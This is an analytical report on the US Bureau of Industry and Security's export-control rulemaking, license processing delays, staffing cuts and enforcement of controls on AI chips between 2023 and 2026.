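
Until September 2025, a company on the Entity List could buy American technology through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed by name. BIS had long known this, because its stated position was that subsidiaries were legally separate. The Treasury Department was stricter in its financial sanctions, which cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties.

On September 29, 2025, BIS released an interim final rule that adopted Treasury's test and took effect the same day, according to Wiley Rein's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"* (2025). Comments were due a month later. Kessler had championed the rule.

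The rule would have saved BIS some work, because officials would no longer have had to find and list every subsidiary. Exporters would instead have had to find out who owned their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) pointed out that exporters who couldn't do so might have had to apply for a license. BIS would then have had to do some of the research itself, when reviewing applications that involved companies with obscure owners.

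This may be what career staff meant when they reportedly warned Kessler, though the person familiar with the bureau's operations called that account a misrepresentation. Even if staff did give the warning, it seems to have been about a different problem from the one that stopped the rule. Within days, China announced sweeping limits on American access to rare earth magnets and cited the rule as part of the reason.

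On November 1, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a one-year suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule as part of trade negotiations with China, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The suspension took effect on November 10 and covered companies everywhere, not only Chinese ones.

BIS closed a gap that it had tolerated for years once its leaders wanted to, and the White House reopened it as a concession to China. Nothing in this history suggests a shortage of people to draft rules. The problem was that officials misjudged how China would respond. Specialists in China policy might have helped them predict it, but trade negotiators and political leaders share the blame.

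The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. On September 23, Bessent announced that the truce would run for two more months, but he did not say whether the suspension would also be extended. Exporters did not find out until six weeks later, on November 5, when BIS issued a notice extending the suspension through January 10, 2027.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) was issued only to change a date, but it gives two different publication dates for the original rule, September 20 and September 30, 2025. September 30 is correct, and the error has no legal effect. The law firm Crowell & Moring repeated the wrong date in its summary, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

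Crowell & Moring also noted that BIS had not considered the public comments on the rule when it issued the extension, about a year after the comments were due. BIS may not have had the staff to analyze them, or may have seen no point in doing so while the rule was being used as leverage in negotiations. The rule remains in the regulations and will take effect again after January 10 unless the government acts again.

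### The remote access rule

A company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing power over the internet, for example from a data center in Malaysia. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS said that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

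The opinion did little harm in 2009, when BIS had no special controls on AI chips. It left a gap from October 2022, when BIS stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. A year later BIS asked the public for comments on cloud computing services, so its officials had certainly noticed the gap by then. BIS issued a rule on November 16, 2026, three years after asking for comments.

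BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it this authority, but the bill did not pass. Doubts about legal authority explain the years of delay better than a lack of drafters does, especially since the eventual drafting seems to have been quick. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported in late August 2026 that a small group had been working on the rule in recent weeks.

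In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and ordered BIS to issue it. Agencies don't normally announce that others wrote their regulations.

BIS may no longer have had enough people to write such a rule, or its leaders may not have wanted it. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), an Axios report based on six unnamed sources, supports the second explanation. Its sources said that President Trump had approved action in May, in August and on November 5 against the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick and Kessler had held it up. A Commerce spokesperson denied the allegation that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the others.

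The report was about companies suspected of diverting chips, chiefly the data center company Megaspeed, and did not mention the remote access rule. But the two institutions that wrote the rule were led by people who had been pressing Commerce to act. Bessent runs the Treasury, and Marco Rubio, who sided with Bessent against Lutnick in that argument, is the national security adviser.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its main controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, expanded them in October 2023, and published corrections and clarifications in April 2024. In January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing requirements for advanced chips to most of the world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, two days before companies had to begin complying with most of its requirements.

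BIS staff still have to run the rule and answer questions about it, including wording that other agencies are said to have written. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, lists as contacts the directors of BIS's regulatory policy division and its division for AI, computers and telecommunications.

The rule gives BIS staff more license applications and company reports to review. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS. According to WilmerHale, these reports are monthly and must include detailed product information. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab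 Emirates also need a license unless every party is on a preapproved list.

Under a separate requirement, data centers outside the United States need a license to provide more than 12 million points of computing power to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The points are the sum of the chips' scores. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cited a similar estimate of 750 from the news site TechCrunch. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have totaled about 32 million points, nearly three times the limit.

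Licensing officers will have to work out who a data center's customers are, who owns them, whether several data centers count as one, and whether an intermediary is passing computing power on to someone else. These cases will probably be few compared with the roughly 30,500 applications BIS processed in 2025, but they will mostly need specialists in chips and corporate ownership, who are already scarce.

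Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies must have a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026. BIS's limit for settling an application is also 90 days, so a company that applied just a week after the rule took effect could miss the deadline even if BIS decided on time.

Lawyers found gaps in the text within days. WilmerHale noted that the text does not define "remote access", does not specifically define the "significant" computing power that triggers the 90-day deadline, and does not identify the prohibition that those licenses would lift. Morrison Foerster called some of the text's statements about the legality of earlier data center contracts "contestable". Holland & Knight warned of immediate disruption for some Israeli chip designers, because Israeli companies cannot qualify for the temporary "authorized" status open to designers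 from Taiwan and many allied countries.

Some of these gaps may be deliberate, since vague wording gives officials more discretion. Others look like the work of people who do not handle these regulations every day, which would fit if Treasury and White House staff did most of the drafting. If so, BIS had some of the necessary knowledge and the administration did not make full use of it. But the evidence for this is thin, because BIS's own specialists left comparable faults in the 2023 rules.

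### Staff cuts and the rules that followed

Jacob Feldgoise, a data analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Bloomberg that staff cuts reduce BIS's capacity to draft and revise rules and to foresee and limit their side effects. This is almost certainly right, since fewer people can do less, but it does not establish whether limited capacity held the rules back.

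For speed, there are four actions since the cuts began in which leaders announced a decision and BIS then had to produce the legal text:

| Action | Leaders' announcement | BIS's text | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the affiliates rule | November 1, 2025 | November 10, 2025 | 9 |
| Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China | December 8, 2025 | January 13, 2026 | 36 |
| Extending the suspension | September 23, 2026 | November 5, 2026 | 43 |
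| Formally ending the AI Diffusion Rule | May 2025 | November 16, 2026 | about 550 |

Leaders' urgency fits these drafting times better than the number of drafters does. If drafting capacity had determined the timing, the hardest texts should have taken longest, but BIS took a week longer to change one date than to write the H200 rule, with its technical limits, sales caps and laboratory tests. It also produced the quickest text during a government shutdown. The exception is the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule, where a shortage of drafters could have mattered a good deal because the work was intricate and no leader seems to have been in a hurry.

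Additions to the Entity List are also rules, and BIS has made none since October 2025. The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*, a Reuters story, reported that the administration had held off adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Much of the research on those companies was already done.

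Feldgoise's point about side effects is harder to test. BIS had more staff and more experience than it does now when it failed to foresee the A800 and when it published errors in 2023. This is evidence against blaming such defects on the cuts, but it is consistent with the view that BIS was always too small. Staff reportedly foresaw trouble with the affiliates rule, but Kessler went ahead with it. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, attributed much of the agency's dysfunction to its leaders' distrust of career staff. If she is right, hiring more people to warn of problems would achieve little unless its leaders listened to them.

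BIS also had no office to evaluate the effects of its export controls. Kevin Wolf told the 2023 House hearing that the Commerce Department should have one, Export Compliance Daily reported. He said the Treasury had recently created such an office for its sanctions. The office would need only a small staff. It might have pressed for the A800 fix sooner by tracking what Nvidia was selling in China.

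Five cases are too few to measure how much harm a staff shortage does. They are also a biased sample, because lawyers and reporters write most about rules that go wrong. Since the cuts, BIS has written only two of the prominent chip rules itself, on affiliates and on the H200, so there is almost no evidence for comparing the quality of its rules before and after the cuts.

The cases still show that BIS can write a complicated chip rule quickly with a reduced staff, and that it issued defective rules before the departures of 2025. But the published record does not include rules that nobody had time to propose. If an engineer who would have noticed a weak threshold in 2025 had already left, there is no draft or delay to count. Dated internal drafts, with a record of who worked on them and for how long, would be much better evidence than publication dates.

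BIS's drafters will come under pressure again in early 2027, when they may have to handle three deadlines on last year's budget. The suspension of the affiliates rule ends on January 10, comments on the remote access rule close on January 19, and the data centers' deadline falls on February 17.

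## License processing times and surveys of exporters

Licensing delays are easier to measure than rulemaking delays because each application has a filing date and usually a decision date. BIS's average processing time rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. Most of that increase came before the staff departures of 2025 and Jeffrey Kessler's arrival as head of the bureau. Exporters have reported much longer waits since then, but the official average could exclude many of them because it covers only completed cases.

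### BIS's own figures

| Period | Applications processed | Average time | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days | 85% |
| Calendar 2024 | about 40,700 (inferred) | 60 days | not published |
| Calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | 62 days | not published |

According to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, the Bureau of Industry and Security returned 13 percent of that year's license applications without action and denied 2 percent. The 38-day processing time included reviews by the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

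The figures for 2024 are incomplete. In the July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren was still asking the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for its 2024 annual report. The 60-day average comes from the BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, which does not give the number of applications for 2024. The 40,700 in the table is an inference from TTNews, whose sources said the number of applications processed fell by roughly 25 percent in 2025.

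Warren's letter compared 62 days with 38 and left out the 2024 figure of 60, which makes BIS's current leaders look responsible for the whole increase. Those leaders published the 2024 figure and benefit from it, but nobody has shown that it is wrong.

A pause on firearms licenses probably contributed to the slower processing in 2024. In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped processing many applications to export firearms for what it said would be 90 days, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Commerce Department Announces 90-Day Pause on Firearms and Ammunition Export Licenses*. Firearms made up 16 percent of applications in fiscal 2023. The pause probably doesn't explain the full 22-day increase in the overall average, because it would have had to add about 137 days to every firearms application, and it exempted some destinations.

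A shortage of staff could explain some of the rest. If the 40,700 figure is right, BIS processed about 7 percent more applications in 2024 than in fiscal 2023, with a licensing unit barely larger than in 2013. When staff are already almost fully occupied, a small increase in work can lengthen a queue a lot. BIS also took an average of 201 days to answer a product classification request in fiscal 2023, although it handled a third fewer requests than ten years earlier. Engineers do most of this classification work. These figures from before 2025 are better evidence of a long-standing shortage than the 2025 averages, though harder chip cases could also have slowed the work.

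BIS described its 62-day average as well below the 90-day legal limit. But the limit applies to each application, so BIS could exceed it thousands of times and still average 62 days. The U.S. Code also records Congress's view that BIS should generally decide within 30 days, and even the 2023 average was longer than that.

The average also leaves out applications that are still pending. If BIS receives 100 applications on January 1, decides 80 after 50 days and leaves the other 20 undecided all year, its average for the year is 50 days. The other 20 count only when BIS decides them, and then they raise the average for a later year.

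Long waits for China applications can also be hard to see in the overall average. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2024) counted 189,814 applications over fiscal years 2018 to 2022, of which 24,048, or about 13 percent, were for China. The South China Morning Post quoted Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, as saying that applications for China took about 77 days on average, compared with 40 for all applications. If the average for China had doubled to 154 days and nothing else had changed, the overall average would have risen only to about 50 days.

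### Waiting times in the chip industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main trade group for American chip companies, collected data from members including Intel, AMD and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. These members' export licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to TTNews, which did not report how many companies or licenses the average covers.

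TTNews noted that 76 days was about double the 38 days of fiscal 2023, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 38 days cover every kind of item, destination and applicant over a full year, and nearly half of those applications were for firearms or for military parts whose licensing BIS took over from the State Department. SIA's 76 days cover only its own members' applications to export chips to selected allies over six months. SIA, whose members want faster approvals, cited the figure in a letter asking the Commerce Department for them.

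The bias could be in either direction. Sales to allies should be easier to approve than sales to China, which would make 76 days more worrying than it looks. But a person familiar with BIS's operations told TTNews that chips for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, SIA was measuring unusually difficult cases. A fair comparison would need the same companies' waits for the same countries in 2023. The 76-day figure is 27 percent longer than the official average for 2024, not twice as long, but BIS had not yet published that average when the story came out.

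A survey with a better-documented method found much longer waits. For CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, Philip Luck and Kate Koren surveyed exporters through SIA and two other trade groups between January and March 2026. They received 31 usable responses, mostly from large chip companies. Of those that answered the timing question, 56 percent reported an average wait of more than 180 days, and only 22 percent reported an average within the legal limit. These percentages are consistent with 27 companies answering, in which case they represent 15 and six companies.

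Luck and Koren acknowledged that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Koren had left BIS that January, so she had inside knowledge but may also have had opinions about her former bosses. One company put its delayed exports at $6.5 billion, although all American exports under BIS licenses in fiscal 2023 totaled $8.5 billion. CSIS treated that answer as an extreme outlier.

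The third set of data comes from a survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business with China. The council ran the survey in July 2026 and published it in August, and Zheng (2026) reported the results in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*. The survey had 31 respondents, and 95 percent named long review times as a challenge.

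The 95 percent figure represents 20 of the 21 companies that answered the question. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags*, an NPR story, applied it to all 31 companies, but no whole number out of 31 rounds to 95 percent. The question was about challenges in general, and a smaller share, 71 percent, reported delays in getting a license for China.

Two-thirds of the companies reported licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent reported licenses pending for one to two years. These are percentages of companies, not applications, so a company that files 200 applications a year and waits four months for one of them counts the same as a company whose applications are all delayed. Even fewer companies answered about lost business. The percentages are all consistent with 11 or 22 respondents, so the 36 percent that lost at least tens of millions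 of dollars could be as few as four companies.

The council argues that BIS should give more weight to whether foreign competitors already sell the same item, so it has a reason to stress lost sales. Still, 56 percent of companies said comparable licenses used to take one to three months. This claim is modest, since that wait is close to BIS's own averages or longer, which makes the answers about longer waits somewhat more believable.

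The same large chip companies may well have contributed to all three sources, so the sources can't be treated as independent, and none used a random sample. They are good evidence that some major exporters waited far longer than 62 days, but they don't show how common such waits were. A chip company can wait 200 days while BIS's average stays near 60, because BIS counts each application once and most applications have nothing to do with chips.

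### The fall in volume in 2025

The person familiar with BIS's operations told TTNews that the agency processed fewer licenses in 2025 because companies filed 15 percent fewer applications than in 2024 and the government was shut down for 43 days in the autumn.

The drop in applications and the shutdown could together account for the whole fall in the number BIS processed. With 15 percent fewer applications, BIS would have processed 85 percent as many as before. The shutdown took up 43 of 365 days, or 12 percent of the year, leaving 88 percent. Multiplying the two gives 0.85 × 0.88 ≈ 0.75, a fall of 25 percent.

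The calculation assumes that BIS processed nothing during the shutdown and did not catch up in the remaining seven weeks of the year. BIS wrote only that the shutdown "slowed" reviews. If it had worked at half speed during those 43 days, the expected fall would be about 20 percent, which would leave about 2,000 applications unexplained. The calculation also counts the shutdown twice if companies filed fewer applications because the government was closed.

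BIS caused part of the drop in applications by easing its own rules. In 2024 it removed many license requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom, and applications for those countries then fell by about half in early 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). But several companies told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing some sales because licensing had become too unpredictable. For those companies, the delays caused the lower demand that officials cite to explain the lower output.

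Even if the official explanation is right, it implies a growing backlog. If BIS kept pace with applications in 2024, a 15 percent drop from 40,700 would mean about 34,600 new applications in 2025. BIS processed about 30,500, so the backlog would have grown by about 4,100.

The shutdown also can't explain the long waits earlier in the year, because it began in October and SIA's 76-day figure covers January to June. On August 1, Reuters reported that turmoil at BIS and the loss of staff had stalled thousands of applications, in a story republished by Marine Link as *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

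Having thousands of applications open may be normal. An agency that receives about 110 applications a day and takes 60 days to process each one will always have around 6,600 open. To judge whether the queue was abnormal that August, one would need to know how many applications had stalled completely.

### The pause in early 2025

Leaders ordered at least part of the early delay. BIS told its licensing officers to "hold without action" all new applications filed after February 5, 2025, according to Buchanan's *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications*. This notice from the law firm was based partly on what officers told its lawyers. TTNews reported that the pause lasted months, citing a person familiar with the pause and photographs of an officer's written procedures.

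SIA gave its members a milder account in an internal message, which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) described. It said there was no "formal hold". James Rockas, then the acting head of BIS, had asked to review licenses to check that they matched the new administration's policy, and officers had put some on hold while they waited. SIA expected normal processing to return as BIS filled its senior posts. By this account, BIS was short of political appointees rather than licensing officers.

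Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, said he knew of no earlier freeze on this scale. In late February, Export Compliance Daily checked the government's tracking website and found that some of the held applications had moved to other agencies for review. BIS reinstated the pause in late March, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025). The timing of these stops and starts fits decisions by leaders much better than a gradual loss of staff.

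In June, Tim Mooney, acting director of the division that writes BIS's regulations, told an advisory committee that licenses were still moving but that some were taking "a little bit longer". A committee member replied that they had not seen a license come out since January, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025). Katherine Moy, a trade lawyer at Microsoft, said licensing had "basically ground to a halt".

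Mooney also acknowledged delays in advisory opinions, in which BIS tells a company whether a planned transaction needs a license. Many of the pending requests were about advanced computing. He attributed the delays to hard questions involving policy and to new steps for clearing documents, and did not mention a lack of staff. Officials may avoid complaining about cuts in public, but he had no obvious reason to invent the extra clearance steps.

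### Review by Kessler and Lutnick

After the pause, the most common complaint was about Kessler's personal review of licenses. Besides Bloomberg's sources, one current and two former BIS employees told NPR that he screened every application. They thought he was afraid of making a wrong decision. The current employee said there was no clear pattern in what he looked for.

TTNews's sources said that earlier heads of BIS rarely weighed in on individual applications. The regulations give the under secretary no defined role in licensing apart from appeals. According to the sources, Kessler has a computer system that speeds up his checks and lets him block any license. They also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded to make the final decision and had delayed chip licenses.

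Kessler probably can't read every application closely. BIS processed about 122 per working day in 2025, and spending two minutes on each would take him about four hours a day. He may look at most only briefly, or stop a few and let the rest through.

The person familiar with BIS's operations who denied that tighter control had caused a backlog also told TTNews that the accounts of Lutnick's involvement were false. TTNews reported that Kessler told an all-staff meeting in February 2026 that there was no pause and that BIS's statistics showed no change in the licenses it issued. Some employees groaned, according to people familiar with his remarks, but the person familiar with BIS's operations disputed this account too.

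The official average processing time is the best evidence for the denial, because it rose by only two days in 2025 despite a pause, a shutdown and a smaller staff. But the 15 percent drop in applications should have shortened the average, which would also exclude any application that Kessler was still holding at the end of the year.

The administration also defends closer review as the way to end the rubber-stamping of license applications. The 2 percent denial rate in fiscal 2023 is consistent with its claim that applications were rubber-stamped, and so is the small number of disputes. The reviewing agencies and BIS took 614 applications to the Operating Committee that year, and 45 of those went on to the next level.

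But a low denial rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because companies often avoid filing applications they expect BIS to deny. Also, a third of the applications that year were for military parts, whose main buyers included Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. If closer review caught more bad sales, BIS's approval rate should have fallen in 2025, at least for similar cases. BIS published the rate for fiscal 2023 but not for 2025, so nobody outside the government can check whether it fell.

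### Shifting policy towards China

Koren told NPR that decisions were delayed because BIS's leaders were unsure whether to put national security or American sales first. She said this uncertainty began with President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in October 2025, after which the administration rolled back some stricter controls. She also mentioned "massive turnover" at BIS.

Indecision over China had already begun by May 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025) reported that BIS was holding many applications for China that month, though a senior official denied that licensing officers had orders to change how they handled them. In early 2026 several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to get stuck at final approval, waiting for guidance from BIS's leaders.

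CSIS found a median wait of 210 days among 20 companies that named China as a main market, compared with 135 days among seven that did not. The difference is in the expected direction, but the second group is very small, China cases are harder, and CSIS asked each company for a single average across all its destinations. The 135-day median may be more interesting, because uncertainty about China does not easily explain a wait of more than four months at companies that mainly sell elsewhere.

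Lost staff could better explain the delays. At least 15 licensing officers had left, and companies in the CSIS survey complained that their applications waited a long time to be assigned to anyone and that BIS had too little semiconductor expertise. A staff shortage should cause such waits. But the officers left in the same months that leaders paused licensing and tightened their review, so the timing alone cannot show how much each contributed.

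### Records in separate systems

Poor access to information slows some cases regardless of how many staff the agencies have. GAO found that BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, while the reviewing agencies work in a classified one run by the Defense Department. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a third system, a secret-level website that only a limited number of reviewers can open. It shares other material by classified email, but only when agencies disagree and are preparing for a meeting.

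When reviewers recommend denial just to obtain a document that a colleague already has, they take up the time of senior officials in four departments.

Starting disputes to get information probably has little effect on the average wait. Even if all 614 disputes in fiscal 2023 had been started for this reason, and each had added 60 days, the overall average would have risen by only one day. The practice matters more for the quality of decisions, because disputed cases are likely to be the most sensitive, and a reviewer who doesn't start a dispute may approve a sale without seeing BIS's report on the buyer.

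BIS told GAO that it would help to let its documents pass into the Defense Department's system and to build a single portal for classified material. It had requested $3.5 million for 2025 to begin modernizing its technology more broadly, which is less than a dozen engineers would cost at the rates in its budget requests. Money is only part of the problem, since BIS said that Defense would have to add any new functions to the classified system.

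### Data that would separate the causes

The most useful evidence would be the dates on which each application entered and left each stage of review. Average times for the whole process don't show whether an application spent 60 days waiting for an engineer or for Kessler.

A House bill would require BIS to report some of this every quarter. According to Congress Docket's *H.R. 8289*, BIS would have to give the number of applications at each stage, along with average and median times by country and type of item. A pile-up at one stage would suggest a particular cause:

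| Where applications wait | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Received, with no further action | Too few licensing officers |
| On hold | A pause or an unsettled policy |
| Referred to another agency | Too few reviewers at Defense, Energy or State, or missing information |
| Signed off by the licensing officer but not countersigned | Review by managers or political leaders |

The categories would be imperfect, because an officer with too many cases might put some on hold, and a large number of referred applications could mean only that BIS had just sent out a batch. Median times would help identify such a batch and would show whether a few very old cases were distorting the average.

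Congress has already passed a narrower law, which since August 2025 has required BIS to report each year on applications to supply listed companies in countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025). The reports must include the applicant, the recipient, the item, its value and whether BIS approved the sale. They could show whether BIS had become stricter towards those companies, but they leave out nearly all sales to allies, where delays are hardest to justify on security grounds.

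BIS could also compare waits across its licensing divisions, which handle different kinds of items. Some divisions presumably lost many officers in 2025 and others few, while Kessler's review reportedly applied to nearly all divisions. If waits grew most where the most officers left, that would be strong evidence that a staff shortage caused the increase. If waits grew by about the same amount everywhere, the cause would more likely be the pause or Kessler's review. The comparison should end before November 2026, when the remote access rule began to add work for chip specialists.

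## Enforcement staff, inspections and smuggled chips

Licensing only covers companies that apply for a license. Export Enforcement has to find the ones that don't apply or that lie on their applications. In fiscal 2026 it had 299 positions for this work and 25 officials stationed abroad. These staff cover every controlled product, from rifles to aircraft parts, and few of the cases they completed in 2025 involved chips. In Megaspeed, the best-known chip case, the longest delay came after inspectors had visited the company.

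### Results in fiscal 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security reported these results for the year in its annual report:

| Result | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| End-use checks | 1,840 |
| Detentions of goods | 705 |
| Warning letters | 455 |
| Seizures | 232 |
| Criminal convictions | 65 |
| Completed administrative actions | 53 |
| Civil penalties | $108.1 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $170.8 million |

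The checks took place in 73 countries. Export control officers carried out about 88 percent of them, or roughly 1,620.

BIS does not publish how many of its end-use checks involved AI chips, how many took place in Southeast Asia, or how many officers cover that region, where prosecutors say smugglers have routed servers worth billions of dollars. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that one officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The August 2025 law on reporting license applications for listed companies also requires annual reports on end-use checks involving them, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). Those reports will not cover checks on a data center in Malaysia if BIS has not listed its owner.

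The convictions give a better idea of how agents spend their time. BIS describes 63 of the 65 cases, and courts sealed the other two. Twenty-eight of the 63 were for guns, ammunition or gun parts. Two involved semiconductor technology, and none involved AI chips.

This does not mean agents ignored AI chips. Criminal cases take years, and the chip controls only began in October 2022. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’ list*, the Commerce and Justice Departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump. BIS agents helped lead the largest case that BIS has described. In that case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China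 through companies in Southeast Asia.

### A few very large penalties

Total civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in calendar 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and most of the increase came from two cases. Kessler cited the increase to Congress as proof that enforcement had changed dramatically.

On July 28, 2025, BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million on Cadence, an American company that makes chip design software, for supplying a Chinese military university on the Entity List. That was 88 percent of the total civil penalties BIS imposed that fiscal year. A criminal fine of $78.5 million followed in August. The other case involved helicopter parts sent to the Philippines, and most of the charges were for aircraft fraud and similar offenses. The company and one man in that case together owed $75.3 million.

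The two cases account for about $249 million, or 77 percent of the 2025 total. Without them, penalties would still have been about $75 million, nearly five times the 2024 figure, though this is a much smaller increase than the one in total penalties.

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS had already doubled the previous year's administrative penalties. Again, a single settlement was large enough to account for this. In February, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, for exports to a listed company. That is more than twice the $108 million BIS imposed in all of 2025.

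Annual penalty totals depend on which large cases close that year, and they reflect work begun years earlier. An investigation generally takes four to five years from opening to closing, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026). A typical case that closed in 2025 would therefore have begun around 2020 or 2021. Current leaders can take credit for demanding large settlements, but earlier staff probably found many of the violations. Similarly, an agent who starts work in 2027 may not add much to the penalty totals until 2031.

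Penalties also do not measure the share of violations that BIS catches. If 100 companies break the rules each year, and BIS catches five small ones in the first year and five large ones in the second, penalties could rise twentyfold while the share caught stays at 5 percent.

BIS's own targets have the same limitation. *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology*, a performance plan from Alan Estevez's time as head of the agency, called for 15 percent more enforcement outcomes and more end-use checks by September 2025. An agency can meet both targets even if smuggling grows faster than its enforcement outcomes and checks.

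### How BIS chose and followed up its checks

The inspector general's Russia audit, published in May 2026, is the best evidence on whether BIS was short of inspectors or used them badly, and it found some of both.

In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations. BIS recorded 2,988 checks in those two years. If the officers did 88 percent of them, as in 2025, each averaged about 120 a year, or roughly one every two working days, including travel and reports. At that rate, they probably had little time to spare.

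Eight specialists in the United States chose which shipments the officers should check. They searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked the results in spreadsheets. One looked at shipments up to 12 months old, and another went back five years. None had done a risk assessment, most did not say they used the agency's guide to choosing high-risk targets, and one was not familiar with the guide.

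BIS objected that the auditors had ignored its limited resources, and said that its number of officers and travel budget determine how many checks it can make. The auditors replied that limited resources made it more important to choose the riskiest shipments. Both points are reasonable, but the auditors' point applies at any staffing level. BIS also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying a fixed number would push officers to rush. As with its missing workforce plan, BIS was asking for more people without estimating how much work needed doing.

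BIS defended the quality of its checks by noting that almost 20 percent of those related to Russia and Belarus had a result other than "favorable". The auditors counted 132 such results among 676 checks. But 94 of the 132 were "unverified", meaning that the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused to cooperate or could not be found. Only 38 checks, or about 6 percent of the total, found signs of a violation. An unverified result can still be useful, since it is a warning sign when a company has no office at its stated address.

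It is only valuable if someone acts on it. BIS was supposed to put all 94 of those buyers on an internal watch list, which triggers closer screening of later license applications. It never added 15 of them, and it added 19 only after the auditors asked. BIS blamed the heavy workload at the height of the Russia sanctions, which is direct evidence that a staff shortage did some harm.

A second audit gives clearer evidence of management problems. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed all 642 post-shipment checks that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of these, and BIS had not closed the other 76 on time. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

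Managers did not know about these weaknesses until the auditors told them. The case-tracking software cannot send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each file to see whether it is overdue. Better software would cost money, but a supervisor could have tracked the 642 checks in a spreadsheet. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, and blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses.

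Coverage was also uneven. In February 2025, GAO found in a separate audit of firearms exports that BIS had no officers dedicated to some high-risk regions, where it sometimes relied on Commerce Department staff whose main job is to promote American exports. An official could introduce an American company to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. GAO also recommended job-specific training for new export control officers. Commerce agreed to assess its coverage and formalize the training.

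### From 25 officials abroad to 65

BIS requested funding for fiscal 2027 to increase its enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. How much this would change a smuggler's risk depends on how that risk is measured.

In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment check, or about one in 10,300. If the number of officials grew by a factor of 2.6 and checks rose in proportion, BIS would select about 452, or one in 3,950, so even this large expansion would leave almost all of these exports unchecked.

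But this measure isn't very informative. BIS pointed out in its response to the Russia audit that most American exports fall outside its authority, and that many others, such as farm products, are not worth checking. For AI server smuggling, the more relevant measure is how often BIS checks AI servers.

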